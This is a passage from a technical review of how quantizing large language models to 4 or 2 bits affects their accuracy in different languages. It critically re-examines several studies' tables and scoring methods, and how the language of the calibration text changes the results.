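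They recommend GGUF as the most consistent format, but part of its advantage may come from using more bits. Q4_K_M keeps some tables of weights at 6 bits, so it uses more bits per weight inside the layers than the other methods.

### Bengali into English

The large losses of Llama-3.1-8B probably don't show that 4-bit rounding erased its knowledge of Bengali. Marie and Fujita also ran this model with different settings for choosing the next token, and scored the results with both COMET and chrF, which counts how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with the reference. These are the scores for translation into English when the model always picks the most likely token:

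| Version | Bengali, COMET | Bengali, chrF | French, COMET | French, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72.4 | 32.6 | 81.7 | 58.9 |
| GGUF 4-bit | 67.5 | 18.7 | 81.5 | 59.0 |
| GGUF 2-bit | 70.0 | 34.3 | 80.1 | 56.9 |

For Bengali, the 2-bit copy scored higher than the 4-bit copy on both measures, and higher than the original on chrF. A second pair of copies, made with different calibration text, also scored higher on COMET at 2 bits (72.3) than at 4 bits (63.9). Coarser rounding can't restore knowledge that finer rounding has destroyed, so lost knowledge can't explain why the 4-bit copies scored lower than the 2-bit ones.

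A more likely explanation is that the 4-bit copy often failed to answer in English. A passage left in Bengali shares almost no characters with an English reference, so its chrF would be close to zero, but COMET might still give it a fairly high score. This would explain why chrF fell by 43% and COMET by only 7%. The original model may already have been close to leaving some passages untranslated, so a small change in the weights could determine whether it translated them. Marie and Fujita have published the translations, and reading a sample would show whether the 4-bit copy often failed to answer in English.

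Results in the opposite direction support this interpretation. NF4 lowered the same model's score by 2.3 points when it translated from English into Bengali, compared with 7.7 points from Bengali into English. If rounding mainly damaged the model's ability to handle Bengali word forms, its score should have dropped more when writing Bengali than when reading it.

### Polish and French

Polish and French are the best pair in these tables for testing morphology. Both use the Latin alphabet, and several models have similar scores in the two languages before quantization. Polish nouns and adjectives have seven cases and French nouns have none, though French verbs do change their endings.

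The table gives losses in COMET points. The 4-bit figures are averages over the four methods.

| Model | Original score, from English (French / Polish) | 4-bit loss, from English | 2-bit GGUF loss, from English | 2-bit GGUF loss, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7 / 78.0 | 0.4 / 1.2 | 4.3 / 11.2 | 1.7 / 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8 / 78.6 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 1.6 / 6.1 | 1.2 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.7 / 81.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 3.7 | 1.3 / 3.6 |
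| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 / 82.9 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 1.9 | 1.2 / 0.8 |

When the models translated from English, their scores fell more for Polish than for French in every row of the table. At 4 bits the difference is at most 0.8 points, and it comes from single runs without error estimates. At 2 bits it is too large to dismiss in three of the four models. The difference is also larger when the models translate into Polish than out of it, as one would expect if the main difficulty is choosing the right word endings.

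The amount of training text could produce the same pattern. French has more text on the web than Polish, and Llama officially supports French but not Polish. A model trained on less text in a language would also probably be worse at writing it than at reading it. The comparison is therefore consistent with an effect of morphology, mostly at 2 bits, but doesn't establish one.

Marie and Fujita released the scores for all 110 directions, including Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish and Tamil, so better pairs can be compared. Finnish and Swedish would be a useful pair, because both are written in the Latin alphabet by a few million people in rich countries, but only Finnish has extensive case endings. To test the effect of training text, one could compare Hindi and Marathi in the Llama models, since they share a script and much of their grammar, but only Hindi is on Llama's official language list.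 A COMET point means different things in different languages, so it would be safer to count how often the original model's translation of a passage scores higher than the quantized model's.

### Script and training text

Comparing Zulu and Malayalam in Llama-3.3-70B gives a rough test of whether script affects how much quantization harms translation. Zulu uses the Latin alphabet and Malayalam has its own script, but both build long words from many parts, and the model started from almost the same score when translating into them, 67.5 for Zulu and 67.6 for Malayalam. Averaged over the four 4-bit methods, both lost 0.9 points. With 2-bit GGUF, Zulu lost 8.8 points and Malayalam 4.4, so Zulu lost more despite using the Latin alphabet.

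Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues provide a clearer comparison of languages with different amounts of training text. They tested 4-bit models in Lithuanian, Latvian and Estonian, with Czech and English for reference. Lithuanian, Latvian, Estonian and Czech all use the Latin alphabet and have many case endings, but the first three each have fewer than three million speakers and far less text than Czech. The test was Belebele, which Cohere also used and which has 900 reading questions per language. The approximate results for Llama-3.1-70B are below, in percent. The full-precision scores are the 4-bit scores plus the reported losses.

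| Language | Full precision | 4-bit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 95 | 1 |
| Czech | 91 | 89 | 2 |
| Lithuanian | 89 | 83 | 6 |
| Estonian | 90 | 82 | 8 |
| Latvian | 90 | 78 | 12 |

Czech has seven cases, yet it lost about as little accuracy as English. Lithuanian, Estonian and Latvian lost three to six times as much as Czech, although the model started from nearly the same accuracy in all four. Because these four languages are also roughly equal in morphology and script, differences in training text are the most likely cause. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps, since the standard error of each loss would be about 1.3 points if 15% of the answers had changed.

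The comparison has two weaknesses. The model had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, so some of the lost points may come from badly formatted answers rather than misunderstood passages. The comparison also covers only one model, which is related to the one that lost so much on Zulu with NF4. Gemma-2-27B had no average loss on these questions across the five languages, and lost only 0.1 COMET points on translation. Four of the five languages have rich morphology, but this was not enough to cause a measurable loss in that model.

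The larger losses in Lithuanian, Estonian and Latvian agree with Cohere's finding that languages with less text on the web tended to lose more.

### Words split into many tokens

Token splitting is harder to separate from the other factors because it depends on both grammar and training text. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the most frequent character sequences in a sample of text. When a long word has many possible endings, each form is rare, so the tokenizer splits it. The tokenizer also splits short, common words if the sample contains little of their language.

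*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares Bashkir, a language spoken in Russia, with its better-documented relative Turkish. Both build words by adding one suffix after another. The tokenizer of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, splits the average Bashkir word into 7.8 tokens, compared with 3.6 for Turkish and 1.4 for English. The paper attributes the gap between Bashkir and Turkish to the scarcity of Bashkir text. It rules out script as a cause because every model's vocabulary contains Cyrillic, which Bashkir uses. That argument is incomplete, since a vocabulary can include all the Cyrillic letters but few of the longer Cyrillic sequences that would keep words whole.

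Languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many tokens also tend to have low scores before any quantization. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested 10 models in 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where words were split into more tokens. Each additional token per word was associated with a drop of up to 18.5 points, but the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of the combinations of model and subject. Comparing whole languages therefore can't show whether heavy splitting or the model's already poor performance makes a language fragile under quantization.

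Comparing words within one language would avoid the problem. Researchers could compare Turkish sentences containing a verb form that the tokenizer keeps whole with Turkish sentences containing one that it splits into three or four pieces. Script, training text and the model's overall skill in the language would then be the same for both groups, though the researchers would also have to match the words for frequency. If quantization reversed more of the model's choices on sentences with split forms, that would be good evidence that splitting itself matters.

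### Three Turkish models

Bayram, Kürkçüoğlu and colleagues (2025), in *Türkçe LLM’lerde Nicemleme Dengelemesi*, a study of the trade-offs of quantization, tested three models built for Turkish. Two come from the companies Trendyol and Turkcell, and the third is a version of Llama with further training in Turkish. The researchers made 8-bit and 4-bit copies with bitsandbytes and another 4-bit copy with GPTQ, and ran four classification tests:

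- **TrCOLA** asks whether a sentence is acceptable Turkish. Its faulty sentences include errors of word form, syntax and meaning.
- **SST-2** asks whether a user's review is positive or negative.
- **RTE** asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- **QNLI** asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

TrCOLA has unequal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, so a model could get a high accuracy by always giving the more common answer. Bayram and colleagues therefore score it with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

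MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of acceptable sentences that the model accepts, and TN is the number of unacceptable sentences that it rejects. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences that it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences that it rejects. Guessing scores about 0, and a perfect result scores 1. The other three columns give accuracy in percent.

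| Model | Version | TrCOLA | SST-2 | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trendyol-LLM-7B | Full precision | 0.127 | 90.1 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| | bitsandbytes 4-bit | 0.121 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 58.7 |
| | GPTQ 4-bit | 0.106 | 89.9 | 76.0 | 62.0 |
| Turkish-LLaMA-8B | Full precision | 0.209 | 88.9 | 85.3 | 76.8 |
| | bitsandbytes 4-bit | 0.137 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 76.7 |
| | GPTQ 4-bit | 0.140 | 92.0 | 86.8 | 74.1 |
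| Turkcell-LLM-7B | Full precision | 0.125 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 61.1 |
| | bitsandbytes 4-bit | 0.093 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 60.7 |
| | GPTQ 4-bit | 0.081 | 90.7 | 74.2 | 60.6 |

All six 4-bit copies scored lower than their originals on TrCOLA, and four of the six scored higher on sentiment. These scores contradict part of the study's summary, where Bayram and colleagues write that some quantized copies matched or beat the original on TrCOLA and that full precision was usually best for sentiment.

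The drop on TrCOLA is the closest thing to evidence that 4-bit quantization harms a model's judgement of Turkish grammar. For all three models, the original scored highest, which would happen about one time in 27 if the three versions of each model differed only by chance. The original also scored highest for all three models on QNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if a passage answers a question. Two such results among four tests would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the 4-bit copies probably did get worse at both tasks.

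The size of the loss on TrCOLA is uncertain because the models were already poor at the task before quantization. If the test had equal numbers of good and bad sentences, an MCC of 0.21 would mean getting about 60% of each right, and 0.14 about 57%. Minimal pairs are a more sensitive test, since the model only has to give one sentence a higher probability than the other and doesn't have to generate a verdict.

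Bayram and colleagues suggest that Turkish suffixes may make the model more sensitive to rounding, which could explain some of the differences between tasks. They tested only Turkish, so their results can't show whether quantization harms Turkish more than English. They report only memory use and speed for the 8-bit copies, which used about a third less memory than the originals but ran at less than half the speed. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copies used over 60% less memory than the originals and ran at more than 80% of their speed.

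### A 57% loss in Bangla

Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin report a much larger loss in one model in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost up to 57% of its accuracy in Bangla (also called Bengali), while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. All three quantized copies are labelled 8-bit, so the study doesn't measure the effect of 4-bit rounding.

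The five tests are multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Scores are in percent and changes in percentage points:

| Test | Guessing | GPT-OSS-20B, original | GPT-OSS-20B, 8-bit | Llama change | Qwen change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 36.9 | 23.3 | −2.5 | +0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 44.0 | 18.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 58.4 | 26.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| PIQA | 50 | 64.1 | 49.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
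| BoolQ | 50 | 53.9 | 50.9 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The 8-bit copy of GPT-OSS scored about as well as guessing on every test. The 57% figure is its relative drop on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell from 44.0% to 18.8%, wiping out the original's whole margin above chance. Accuracy on BoolQ fell by only 3 points, but the original scored just 53.9% there, already close to chance. The small drop therefore gives little support to Hossain and colleagues' conclusion that reading comprehension survives quantization better than reasoning.

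The two GPT-OSS versions also differ in training. Hossain and colleagues list the quantized file as gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3-W8A16, a name that refers to 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. In *gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3-W8A16*, the Hugging Face user groxaxo describes making it from Shining Valiant 3. According to Valiant Labs' *gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3*, that model is GPT-OSS-20B with further training for science and reasoning. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of quantization and the extra training.

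Hossain and colleagues call the file's format GGUF and say that they loaded it through llama.cpp. But groxaxo made the file with GPTQ in a different program, LLM Compressor, for use with other software. This result therefore doesn't support the paper's advice to avoid GGUF for reasoning in Bangla. A mismatch between the file and the software could also explain the scores, because a model whose weights load incorrectly would answer at random.

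GPT-OSS-20B's original 4-bit storage is an unlikely cause. Hossain and colleagues list it as a 16-bit model, although OpenAI publishes most of its weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Converting those weights to 8 bits should add little error. If the largest value in a group is 6, an 8-bit grid has steps of 6/127, or about 0.047, so the MXFP4 value 0.5 becomes 0.52. The other values change by less than 1%.

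GPT-OSS can handle Bangla in its 4-bit form. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that the 20B model scores 68 to 77% on a professionally translated Bengali version of MMLU, depending on how long it reasons. These scores are only 3 to 5 points below its French ones. Hossain and colleagues measured 36.9% for the original model on their own Bangla version. They compared the probabilities of the answer options directly, without letting the model reason first, so even their baseline probably understates the model's ability.

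A simple check would be to run the same quantized file on the English versions of the five tests. If it scored at chance on those too, the language could not be the cause.

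## Small models in eight languages

GPT-OSS-20B scored about as well as guessing in Bangla after quantization. In another experiment, small Qwen models scored far below guessing in Hindi even before quantization. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) concludes that 4-bit rounding exposes a "structural collapse" in some languages, but much of that collapse probably comes from how the test reads the models' answers.

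### Four models and two tests

The experiment covered four models small enough for a phone or laptop: Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion weights. The "E" stands for "effective" weights, which exclude large tables that the models use only to look up tokens. Google DeepMind counts 2.3 billion effective weights in E2B and 4.5 billion in E4B, or 5.1 and 8 billion with the tables included.

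Soualhi quantized all four models to NF4 because it needs no calibration text. GPTQ and AWQ use such text, usually in English, so a larger loss in Hindi with those methods could come from the calibration rather than the rounding. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that the calibration language affects the results. Using NF4 rules out calibration as a cause, but the results may not carry over to GPTQ or AWQ, which did less harm than NF4 in Mekala and colleagues' tests.

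The main test was MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of exam questions translated from English. Each has up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. The set has 658 questions per language, and Soualhi's percentages correspond to 588 of them. If quantization changed a fifth of the answers, the standard error of the accuracy loss would be about 1.8 points.

The other test was *Global PIQA* (2025), which asks about everyday matters such as how objects behave or how people prepare food. It has two parts:

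- **Native questions** come from speakers of each language, who wrote them directly in it. There are 100 per language, with two options each.
- **Translated questions** started in English, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. There are 103 per language, with four options each.

Soualhi gives the chance level as 50% for both parts, but guessing on the translated questions would score 25%.

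### Losses by language

These are the MMLU-ProX-Lite scores before and after quantization, in percent:

| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3 → 52.4 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 50.3 → 44.9 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
| Chinese | 39.6 → 39.5 | 54.4 → 50.3 | 44.9 → 36.4 | 61.9 → 58.3 |
| Russian | 51.4 → 44.7 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Japanese | 49.2 → 44.2 | 59.0 → 53.2 | 34.9 → 27.4 | 59.0 → 55.1 |
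| Arabic | 36.9 → 36.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
| Hindi | 49.2 → 44.9 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Swahili | 35.9 → 30.4 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 29.9 → 23.0 |
| Yoruba | 13.3 → 14.3 | 23.0 → 18.2 | 16.3 → 5.6 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Gemma 4 E4B lost 6.6% of its original score in English, 6.9% in Hindi and 23% in Arabic. Qwen3.5-4B lost nothing in English or Russian.

Quantization lowered E4B's scores by 4.3 points in English and 3.9 in Hindi. Soualhi sees a paradox here, because English had the most training text but did not lose less than Hindi. However, the difference between the two losses is well within the noise, and relative to the original scores, English lost the least of the eight languages in this model.

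Swahili's score fell more than English's in all four models, and by 14 to 15% of its original value in the two Gemma models. Swahili has much less text on the web than English and builds long words from many parts, and either property could explain the larger loss. The script can't explain it, because Swahili uses the Latin alphabet. Yoruba does too, so it's odd that Soualhi's conclusion singles out "low-resource non-Latin scripts". Russian also has rich morphology, but its score didn't fall in Qwen3.5-4B, so rich morphology didn't guarantee a loss.

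The results also give little support to the conclusion that quantization harms larger models less. Averaged over the eight languages, the smaller Qwen model lost 8.3 points and the larger one 2.3, but the smaller Gemma model lost 3.3 and the larger one 5.9. Soualhi pooled the two families, which hid the opposite result in Gemma.

### Scores below chance

At full precision, Qwen3.5-4B got 21 of the 588 Hindi questions right, or 3.6%. A model that picked an option at random every time would get about 59 right, with a standard error of 7, so bad luck can't explain the low score. The 2-billion-weight model got 6 right.

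The likeliest explanation is that the scoring program could not find an answer in most of the replies. The standard template, which *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) also uses, asks the model to reason step by step and finish with a set phrase in the language of the question. The program then searches for that phrase and the letter after it. A reply that ends with the English phrase, or gives the right letter in some other wording, scores zero. So does a reply that reaches the length limit too early. The score is therefore a product:

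accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy on the readable answers

At most about 36% of Qwen3.5-4B's Hindi answers could have been readable, because guessing alone would get 10% of the readable answers right, and 36% × 10% gives its Hindi score of 3.6%. If it did as well on its readable answers as it did in Arabic, only about 6% were readable.

The model correctly answered 85% of the native Hindi questions in Global PIQA, where guessing would score 50%, so it can read Hindi. In Yoruba, the larger Qwen model scored 3.6% and the smaller one 16.3%. The larger model probably knows at least as much Yoruba, but it may have departed from the required format more often.

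Soualhi instead attributes the low scores to the quantized models' failure to turn Hindi or Yoruba text into a valid answer, and cites logs in which they produced something else. A formatting problem would explain the logs equally well. Quantization also can't have caused a score of 3.6% at full precision. This removes half of what Soualhi calls a "double dissociation", in which Gemma is fragile in Arabic and Qwen in Hindi.

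Small models often give answers that a scoring program cannot read. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 47.4% of the answers that a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights gave to MMLU-Pro, the English original of this test, compared with 3.3% for Gemma-3-4B. The problem can also affect some languages more than others. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scoring program for mathematics problems that expects a decimal point. This can penalize answers in French and German, which use a decimal comma.

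### How much of the loss is formatting

Several of the largest losses left scores below chance. Qwen3.5-2B fell from 23.6% to 7.5% in Russian, the biggest drop in the table, and to 1.2% in Swahili and 5.6% in Yoruba. Its Russian score was already suspiciously low before quantization, well below its Japanese and Arabic scores. On Global PIQA, the same model lost six points on native Russian questions and one on translated ones, but either loss could be random variation.

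So 4-bit rounding seems to have made this model miss the required format more often. This is a real change in behaviour, but its effect on users depends on what the replies contain. Users can still use a correct answer in an unexpected wording, but they get nothing from endless repetition.

A score well above chance can have the same problem. E4B's fall in Arabic from 48.6% to 37.2% is more than five standard errors, too large to be sampling noise. But suppose 90% of the original's answers were readable and 54% of those were correct. If only 69% of the answers were readable after quantization and the model still got 54% of them right, the score would fall by about as much without any loss of knowledge. On Global PIQA, E4B got only one fewer Arabic question right out of 100 in the native part and four fewer out of 103 in the translated part.

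Soualhi's commands save every reply, so one could separate the two causes without new runs. One could count the unreadable replies, as *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) does for English and Bengali with a "response error rate", the share of replies that don't begin with a valid option. One could also rescore the replies with looser rules. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) first looks for a letter inside the required tags, then accepts a bare letter, a letter followed by text, and finally phrases such as "the answer is". If E4B's Arabic loss shrank under such rules, the difference would be due to formatting.

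### Outlier weights and tokenizers

Soualhi suggests that a few unusually large weights connect some languages to the model's reasoning, and that NF4 clips them. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation, and the NF4 format makes it unlikely. NF4 scales each block of weights to its largest weight, so that weight stays almost unchanged while the smaller ones lose precision. The earlier work by Dettmers that Soualhi cites concerned unusually large activations, which this kind of quantization doesn't round.

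A direct test would be to keep the blocks with the largest weights at 16 bits and check whether E4B's performance in Arabic recovers. Keeping an equal number of randomly chosen blocks at 16 bits would serve as a control.

Soualhi also attributes the Russian losses in Qwen3.5-2B to tokenizer splitting, and the contrast between Arabic and Hindi to differences in vocabulary and training text. But the two Qwen models have the same vocabulary size, as do the two Gemma models, and models in one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training text. The larger Qwen model nevertheless gained 1.6 points in Russian, and the smaller Gemma model lost only 0.7 in Arabic, so properties common to both sizes can't be the whole cause.

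### Native and translated Swahili

On Global PIQA, Qwen3.5-4B lost 1.0 point on native Swahili questions and 11.65 points on translated ones. Soualhi takes this as strong evidence that quantization leaves knowledge intact but cuts the connection the model uses to translate questions into English internally.

The two losses amount to 1 question and 12 questions. Treating the runs as separate samples, as Soualhi does in calculating standard errors elsewhere, gives:

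| Swahili questions | Full precision | 4-bit | Loss in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 74 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Translated | 44 of 103 | 32 of 103 | 11.65 | 6.7 |
| Difference between the losses | – | – | 10.65 | 9.1 |

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 28 points, so it includes zero. Comparing each answer before and after quantization would be more precise. But if 20% of the native answers and 30% of the translated ones had changed, the standard error would be about 7 points, still too large to rule out zero. Some answers would change even without quantization, because token selection on this test was partly random.

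The measured loss also depends on the number of answer options. If rounding leaves the model guessing on ten questions it previously knew, its score on a hundred-question test falls by about 5 points with two options per question and 7.5 with four. The same damage should therefore look one and a half times as large on the translated part, which has four options.

Soualhi also chose this pair from 32 combinations of model and language. Across all 32, the average loss was 2.4 points on native questions and 3.2 on translated ones, a slightly smaller gap than the difference in options alone would predict. The loss was larger on translated questions in only 15 of the 32 combinations. Qwen3.5-4B itself lost 9 points on native Hindi questions and gained 3 on translated ones.

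The interpretation also has a problem, because the model reads Swahili in both the translated and native parts. If it needs an internal route through English, it should need one for both. The native Swahili questions are also not especially local, since only 16% depend on the culture, compared with 60% across all languages.

Translation can still affect what a question measures. Global PIQA dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of its language varieties use one verb for both. Native questions avoid such problems, but their difficulty varies between languages. The translated part is therefore better for comparing languages, while the native part is better for checking whether a model can handle a language as people use it.

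### Chemistry, law and engineering

Soualhi also averaged the MMLU-ProX-Lite losses by subject, over all models and languages. Chemistry and physics each lost 7.5 points and mathematics lost 5.6, while economics and business each lost about 4.8 and law and psychology each lost about 3.7. Soualhi concludes that multi-step reasoning suffers while recall stays robust.

This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' formula for Qwen3, in which reasoning was more sensitive to the number of bits than recall was. But scores in law and psychology still fell, and exam subjects only roughly separate reasoning from recall, since a chemistry question may only require recalling a fact.

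Engineering lost only 3.3 points. Soualhi explains this exception by saying that the subject mostly tests recall. But *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* selects engineering as a reasoning-intensive subject, along with mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science. If that classification is right, engineering's small loss contradicts the pattern.

The averages are also uncertain. Judging by Soualhi's figures, the models answered about 42 questions in each of 14 subjects, in eight languages. If a fifth of the answers changed, the gap of nearly four points between chemistry and law would be about twice its standard error. The true error is larger because each subject's answers all come from the same 42 or so questions. Part of the gap could again be due to formatting, since answers with long calculations may be more likely to end without the required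 phrase.

### With thinking switched off

All four models can write out their reasoning before they reply, which their developers call thinking. Soualhi turned this off so that the extra computation couldn't compensate for the damage from quantization.

This setting is unusual for Qwen3.5-4B, which thinks by default. Qwen reports that the model averages 71.5% on the full MMLU-ProX in 29 languages. In Soualhi's eight languages, the full-precision model averaged 43%, mostly because of low scores in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 2B*, the smaller model doesn't think by default, and thinking raises its score on the English MMLU-Pro from 55.3% to 66.5%.

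The Gemma models did nearly as well in English without thinking as with it. In Soualhi's test, E2B scored 57.3% and E4B 65.5% without thinking. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page reports 60.0% and 69.4% with thinking on the full MMLU-Pro. The gap is probably small because the template includes a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the models could still reason in the visible reply. Soualhi, however, describes the expected output as a single token.

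These results don't show how much a quantized model would lose with thinking on. Soualhi acknowledges that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to detect a mistake, but it also adds steps at which rounding can cause one. Qwen3.5-2B already tends to get stuck in loops while thinking, and 4-bit rounding might make that more frequent. Running the same questions in both modes would settle the question, but it would take more computing time than the original experiment, which ran for 14 hours on one graphics card.

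## The language of the calibration text

By using NF4, Soualhi avoided the English calibration text that GPTQ and AWQ usually rely on. Llama.cpp can also use calibration text, and Collins (2025), in *Quantizing your GGUF models using iterative refinement of the importance matrix*, reports that the easiest samples to find were English or code. Calibrating only on English may put other languages at a disadvantage, because it might protect the weights that English depends on and allow larger errors in the rest. If so, a better sample would shrink the gap between languages without using more bits.

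### How sample text affects the rounding

GPTQ condenses the sample text into one matrix per layer:

H = 2XXᵀ + λI

X holds the layer's inputs when the sample runs through the model, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each entry of H measures how strongly two inputs vary together. After rounding a weight, GPTQ uses the inverse of H to calculate how much to adjust each unrounded weight to compensate for the error. The adjusted weights suit only text in which the inputs vary together as they do in the sample.

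Take the earlier example of two weights, 0.34 and 0.33, that always receive the same input in the sample. Plain rounding turns both into 0.30, while GPTQ turns them into 0.30 and 0.40. Suppose that in another language only the second input is active:

| Active inputs | Original output | Plain rounding | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the sample | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Only the second | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

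GPTQ cuts the error from 0.07 to 0.03 on text like the sample, but raises it from 0.03 to 0.07 on the other text.

Llama.cpp's optional importance matrix uses less information. It records only the average squared size of each input. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (2025), the quantizer then chooses the scale and offset of each block to minimise

weighted error = Σ aᵢ² (qᵢ − wᵢ)²

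where wᵢ is the original weight, qᵢ the restored one and aᵢ the input. AWQ also relies on the size of the inputs and not on how they vary together. A sample in the wrong language should therefore do less harm with these two methods than with GPTQ.

Calibration doesn't help English much at 4 bits either. In vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization*, Llama-3.1-8B has an English perplexity of 6.24 at full precision, 6.96 with plain rounding, 6.92 with GPTQ and 6.85 with importance weighting. Another language can't lose much by missing such a small benefit. The English sample could cause a large gap between languages only if it harmed the model's performance in other languages more than plain rounding does.

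### GPTQ and AWQ in ten languages

This does happen with GPTQ in at least one model. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett) compared 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B made with different calibration texts of equal token count: English, machine translations of it into French, Swahili, Chinese and isiXhosa, and several multilingual mixes. It measured the copies' perplexity on Wikipedia articles in ten languages, seven of them African.

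For the GPTQ copies of Llama, the average perplexity was 21.6 with English text and 18.1 with a mix of the ten test languages. IsiXhosa dominates that average, because its perplexity is 69 at full precision and no other language's is above 18. Percentage increases over full precision give each language equal weight:

| Model | Version | English | Average of the nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain rounding | 14% | 25% |
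| | GPTQ, English text | 13% | 41% |
| | GPTQ, 112 languages | 12% | 23% |
| | GPTQ, the ten test languages | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain rounding | 11% | 9% |
| | GPTQ, English text | 7% | 11% |
| | GPTQ, 112 languages | 9% | 5% |
| | GPTQ, the ten test languages | 9% | 4% |

In Llama, plain rounding harmed the other languages about 12 percentage points more than English. Calibrating GPTQ on English text widened the gap to 28 points and barely helped English. The ten-language mix narrowed the gap to 4 points, but it contained exactly the languages in the test. With a mix of 112 languages, the gap was about as wide as with plain rounding. In Qwen, the gaps were small, and plain rounding harmed English slightly more than the other languages.

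Calibrating on a language usually helped that language. With GPTQ on Llama, matching text lowered perplexity by 4% in French, 8% in Chinese and 11% in isiXhosa compared with English text. The isiXhosa text also lowered perplexity by 10 to 12% in the related languages Sesotho and Zulu. But Swahili text raised Swahili perplexity by 10%. The quantization methods round only the weights and leave the activations at 16 bits, so the cause can't be the one Chimoto and colleagues suggest, that activations in the Swahili sample covered too narrow a range and the quantized model clipped larger values. Poor translation isn't the cause either, since text from the Swahili Wikipedia gave equally bad results.

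The source of the text mattered almost as much as its language. Replacing the English sample from C4, the web collection, with English Wikipedia text lowered Llama's average from 21.6 to 19.4, nearly two thirds of the gain from the ten-language mix. French and isiXhosa Wikipedia text did no better than English Wikipedia text. But when both the calibration and test text came from C4, French, Chinese and isiXhosa all did better than English.

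AWQ was much less sensitive to the calibration language. Calibrating on text in the test language lowered Llama's perplexity by 0.4 to 3.4%, probably because the same few channels have the largest activations in every language. In six languages, however, perplexity was lower after AWQ quantization than before, by 24% in Zulu. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the AWQ copies may have run under different conditions from the original model. The AWQ copies can still be compared with each other.

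### Accuracy with different calibration texts

Chimoto and colleagues also ran the GPTQ copies of Llama on three multilingual tests. XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, XStoryCloze asks for the right ending to a story, and Global MMLU is a translated version of MMLU. The scores are averages over four or five languages, in percent:

| Calibration text | XNLI | XStoryCloze | Global MMLU |
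|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.5 | 65.0 | 48.9 |
| Swahili | 46.2 | 63.0 | 44.3 |
| 112 languages | 45.5 | 65.6 | 50.5 |
| Ten languages | 45.5 | 65.8 | 50.2 |

Calibrating with Swahili text gave the highest XNLI score, but it beat English text by about one standard error. On Global MMLU, it scored 4.6 points lower than English text, a gap of about three standard errors. Most of that gap comes from the French questions, where the score was 57.5% with English text and 44.0% with Swahili text. On the Swahili questions, the score was 37.75% with both.

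The mixes beat English text by at most 1.6 points, which could be chance. So a clear improvement in perplexity produced little measurable improvement in accuracy. The results include no full-precision scores, so they can't show how much quantization reduced accuracy in any language.

Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, calibrated 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ models on text in many languages and tested them in English. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Command-R 35B kept their accuracy whichever language the calibration text was in. With GPTQ, even random punctuation marks worked about as well as ordinary text. Only OPT-6.7B, the older model that Lin and colleagues used to develop AWQ, lost much accuracy, mostly with non-Latin scripts. However, English is an easy test because these models are strongest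 in English, so rounding errors should reverse fewer of their answers.

### English, Norwegian and Malayalam importance matrices

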